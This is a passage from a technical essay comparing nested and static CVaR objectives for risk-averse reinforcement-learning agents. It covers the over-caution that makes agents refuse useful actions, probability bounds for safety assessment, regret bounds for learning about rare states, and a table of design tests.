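They did not try static CVaR with the same models. They expected it to require simulating whole runs, over which model errors accumulate. The closest comparison is CODAC, an existing method that optimises static CVaR without a model of the environment. In the worst tenth of runs, CODAC scored 67.6 on currency exchange, slightly higher than their method, and 26.7 on HIV treatment, much lower than their method.

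### When stopping is dangerous too

Majumdar and Pavone criticize worst-case planning by remarking that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. The same criticism applies to nested CVaR once it saturates. Leaving a private car in the garage is usually only an inconvenience, but in other tasks doing nothing can be more dangerous than acting.

Suppose that 20% of patients die without treatment and the rest recover. At α = 5%, leaving a patient untreated has a nested CVaR of 1. So does the first treatment in the table above, although only 0.25% of treated patients die. If that treatment also always causes a side effect with a cost of 0.01, the agent will refuse to treat the patient. Raising α to 50% corrects the choice, because the nested CVaR is then 0.4 without treatment and 0.09 with treatment, including the side effect. But someone has to notice the problem first,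 and α = 50% may not be cautious enough for other decisions.

Even without rare disasters, nesting can discourage an agent from long tasks. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* analyses a task in which each step gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. When α is below 20%, every added step lowers the nested value. With 100 steps and α = 10%, the expected gain is 80, and even the worst tenth of runs gain about 69 on average. But the nested value is a loss of 100, so an agent maximising it will stay idle if it can.

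A delayed benefit also loses most of its value. The same work considers a reward that the agent receives only if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the run. At α = 10%, nested CVaR raises this chance to 50% at every step. If the reward is ten steps away, the agent has a 60% chance of reaching it but values it as if the chance were about 1 in 1,000.

Designers should include the harm of stopping in the costs, but nested CVaR can still favor stopping too much. It does not inflate a cost of stopping that is known for certain, while it can inflate the danger of continuing at every step. The Brazilian power planners described earlier met this problem in practice when some cautious settings increased both costs and the amount of energy not supplied. Nested CVaR is easier to justify for an agent that can always stop safely and at low cost, such as a slow warehouse vehicle.

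### What a safety assessment needs

People who approve a system or accept its risks usually want to know how likely a disaster is. Rigter suggests that patients could choose between treatments according to their own attitude to risk. A patient can use the fact that a treatment kills 0.25% of people, but not that its nested CVaR is 1.

A nested value can nevertheless provide an upper limit on the probability. Suppose that no cost is negative and that a catastrophe costs at least L. Static CVaR is then at most 2 − α times nested CVaR, as shown earlier. It follows that if the nested value V is below L/2,

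P(catastrophe) ≤ α(2 − α)·V/L

At α = 5%, a nested CVaR of 0.1L guarantees that the probability of catastrophe is below 1%, while a static CVaR of 0.1L gives a tighter limit of 0.5%. Both limits assume that the model is correct, but nested CVaR also covers some model error. If the model understates transition probabilities by up to a factor of 20 at every step, the expected cost is still at most 0.1L, so the probability of catastrophe is at most 10%.

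The nested value gives little information about plans that fail this test. For an all-or-nothing loss over ten steps at α = 5%, it can reach its maximum at any probability of loss from about 1 in 10 trillion to 1. A limit on V can therefore show that some plans are safe, but it may reject others that are far safer than required.

An assessor would also have to choose the length of a step, because shorter steps can raise the nested margin. This choice could matter a great deal for language models. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies nested risk to a method that trains a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. If every token, or word fragment, counted as a step, a 500-token answer would have 500 steps, and even at α = 95% the adversary could make some answers up to 140 billion times as likely.

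Majumdar and Pavone mention chance constraints as a more direct option for yes-or-no events such as collisions. A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. It ignores how far the cost exceeds the threshold, so they consider it unsuitable where the severity of a disaster varies. A designer could still combine it with another objective, for example by minimising the static CVaR of the repair costs while limiting the probability of a collision.

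### The cost of learning about rare states

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn them, and nested CVaR can depend heavily on states that the agent rarely visits. Du and colleagues measure the resulting shortfall as regret, which is the difference in nested CVaR between the best policy and the one the agent uses in each run, summed over all runs.

For K runs of H steps, with S states and A actions, they prove that with high probability their algorithm's regret is at most proportional to

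M × H × S × √(K × H × A) / α

apart from a logarithmic factor. The new element is M, the smaller of 1/α^((H−1)/2) and 1/√w. Here w is the smallest positive probability of being in any state at any step under any policy.

The factor M arises because the agent and the adversary visit states at different rates:

- The agent's error in estimating an action's risk value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n tries. It can try the action only when it actually reaches the state.
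- The error affects the nested value in proportion to the adversary's probability of reaching that state, which can be up to 1/α^(H−1) times the true probability. This ratio also cannot exceed 1/w, because the adversary's probability is at most 1.
- Adding up the errors over all runs turns this ratio into its square root, which gives M.

At α = 5%, the first term is 400 for five steps and about 716,000 for ten. If the rarest state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the second term limits M to 100. The number of runs the algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows with M², which is then at most 10,000.

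A better algorithm could not avoid this in general. Du and colleagues construct a chain of states that ends in an important choice, with a small probability of moving from each state to the next. Nested CVaR depends mainly on that choice. With five states in the chain and a 10% chance of each move, the agent reaches the choice on average once in 10,000 runs, so it learns very slowly which action is best.

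Whether this difficulty matters depends on how harmful the wrong action is. If it does little harm, the high regret is mostly an artefact of measuring it in nested CVaR. If it kills someone, the agent should learn about it, but an agent that minimises expected cost or static CVaR would also struggle to learn this from ordinary experience.

The experiments by Du and colleagues do not show whether nested CVaR's conservatism suits safety-critical agents. Over 10,000 runs, their algorithm had much lower regret than one designed for expected reward and one for exponential utility. But they scored all three by nested CVaR, which only their algorithm was designed to optimise. The chance of reaching each state also depended only on the latest action, so the task had no dangerous state that the agent could reach only through a series of unlikely events.

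A simulator can remove the long wait for rare states by letting the agent start in them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies learning with such a simulator, which can generate a next state for any chosen state and action. But the agent still needs enough samples at each step, and the simulator has to represent the rare states correctly.

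Pariente and Indelman show how sampling errors can build up when an agent plans under partial observation. For three steps, their bound on how far an estimate can fall below the true nested CVaR contains a factor that rises from 6 at α = 1 to 123 at α = 0.1. With the five samples per step used in their experiments and 95% confidence, the bound is over 1,000 times the range of a single step's cost, which is too large to guarantee anything. Reducing it to that range would take about 29 million samples for each action at each step. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the proof does not guarantee that they are.

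The worst case is easier to learn in one respect, because as α approaches 0 the agent needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Du and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose total regret stops growing with the number of runs. The agent still has to discover every relevant transition, which can take a long time if some are rare.

Static CVaR also makes learning harder, because only a fraction α of runs fall in the tail. That fraction does not shrink as runs get longer, but the agent has to track its remaining reserve as well as its state. Muni and colleagues adapt Q-learning to this larger problem, so an agent can learn from experience without first building a model.

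### Conditions that favour each objective

Designers can test many of these arguments on their own system before choosing an objective.

| Test | Result that favours nested CVaR | Result that favours static CVaR with precommitment |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predicted and observed transitions within the same runs | The model often understates danger at several steps of a run | Errors are small, or rarely occur together |
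| Restart the agent partway through a task | It cannot recover its past costs, or the task has no natural start | It can restore its remaining reserve and continue the original plan |
| Make a remote disaster ten times less likely in the model | The risk value falls and the ranking of plans stays sensible | The risk value stays at the worst case |
| Halve the length of a step without changing α | The chosen plan stays the same | The agent becomes much more cautious |
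| Estimate the harm if the agent stops or refuses | A safe and cheap way to stop is always available | Stopping is about as dangerous as continuing |
| Check how often the data include the states that determine the risk value | The data or a reliable simulator cover them well | Only records of complete runs are available |
| Ask what the approving body requires | A limit on expected cost that allows for errors at every step | The average cost of the worst runs |

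If the model is reliable and the only aim is to make an all-or-nothing disaster as unlikely as possible, neither objective is necessary, and it is simpler to minimise the disaster's probability.

When the tests disagree, designers can compare both kinds of agent at the same average cost. They should record the number and severity of disasters, first in the original model and then in versions altered to reflect its plausible errors, including hazards it leaves out. They should also count the harm caused by stopping or refusing. If nested agents cause less harm, their extra caution is useful. If they cause less harm only in the altered models, the caution is useful because it protects against model error, and designers should set α according to the size of those errors.
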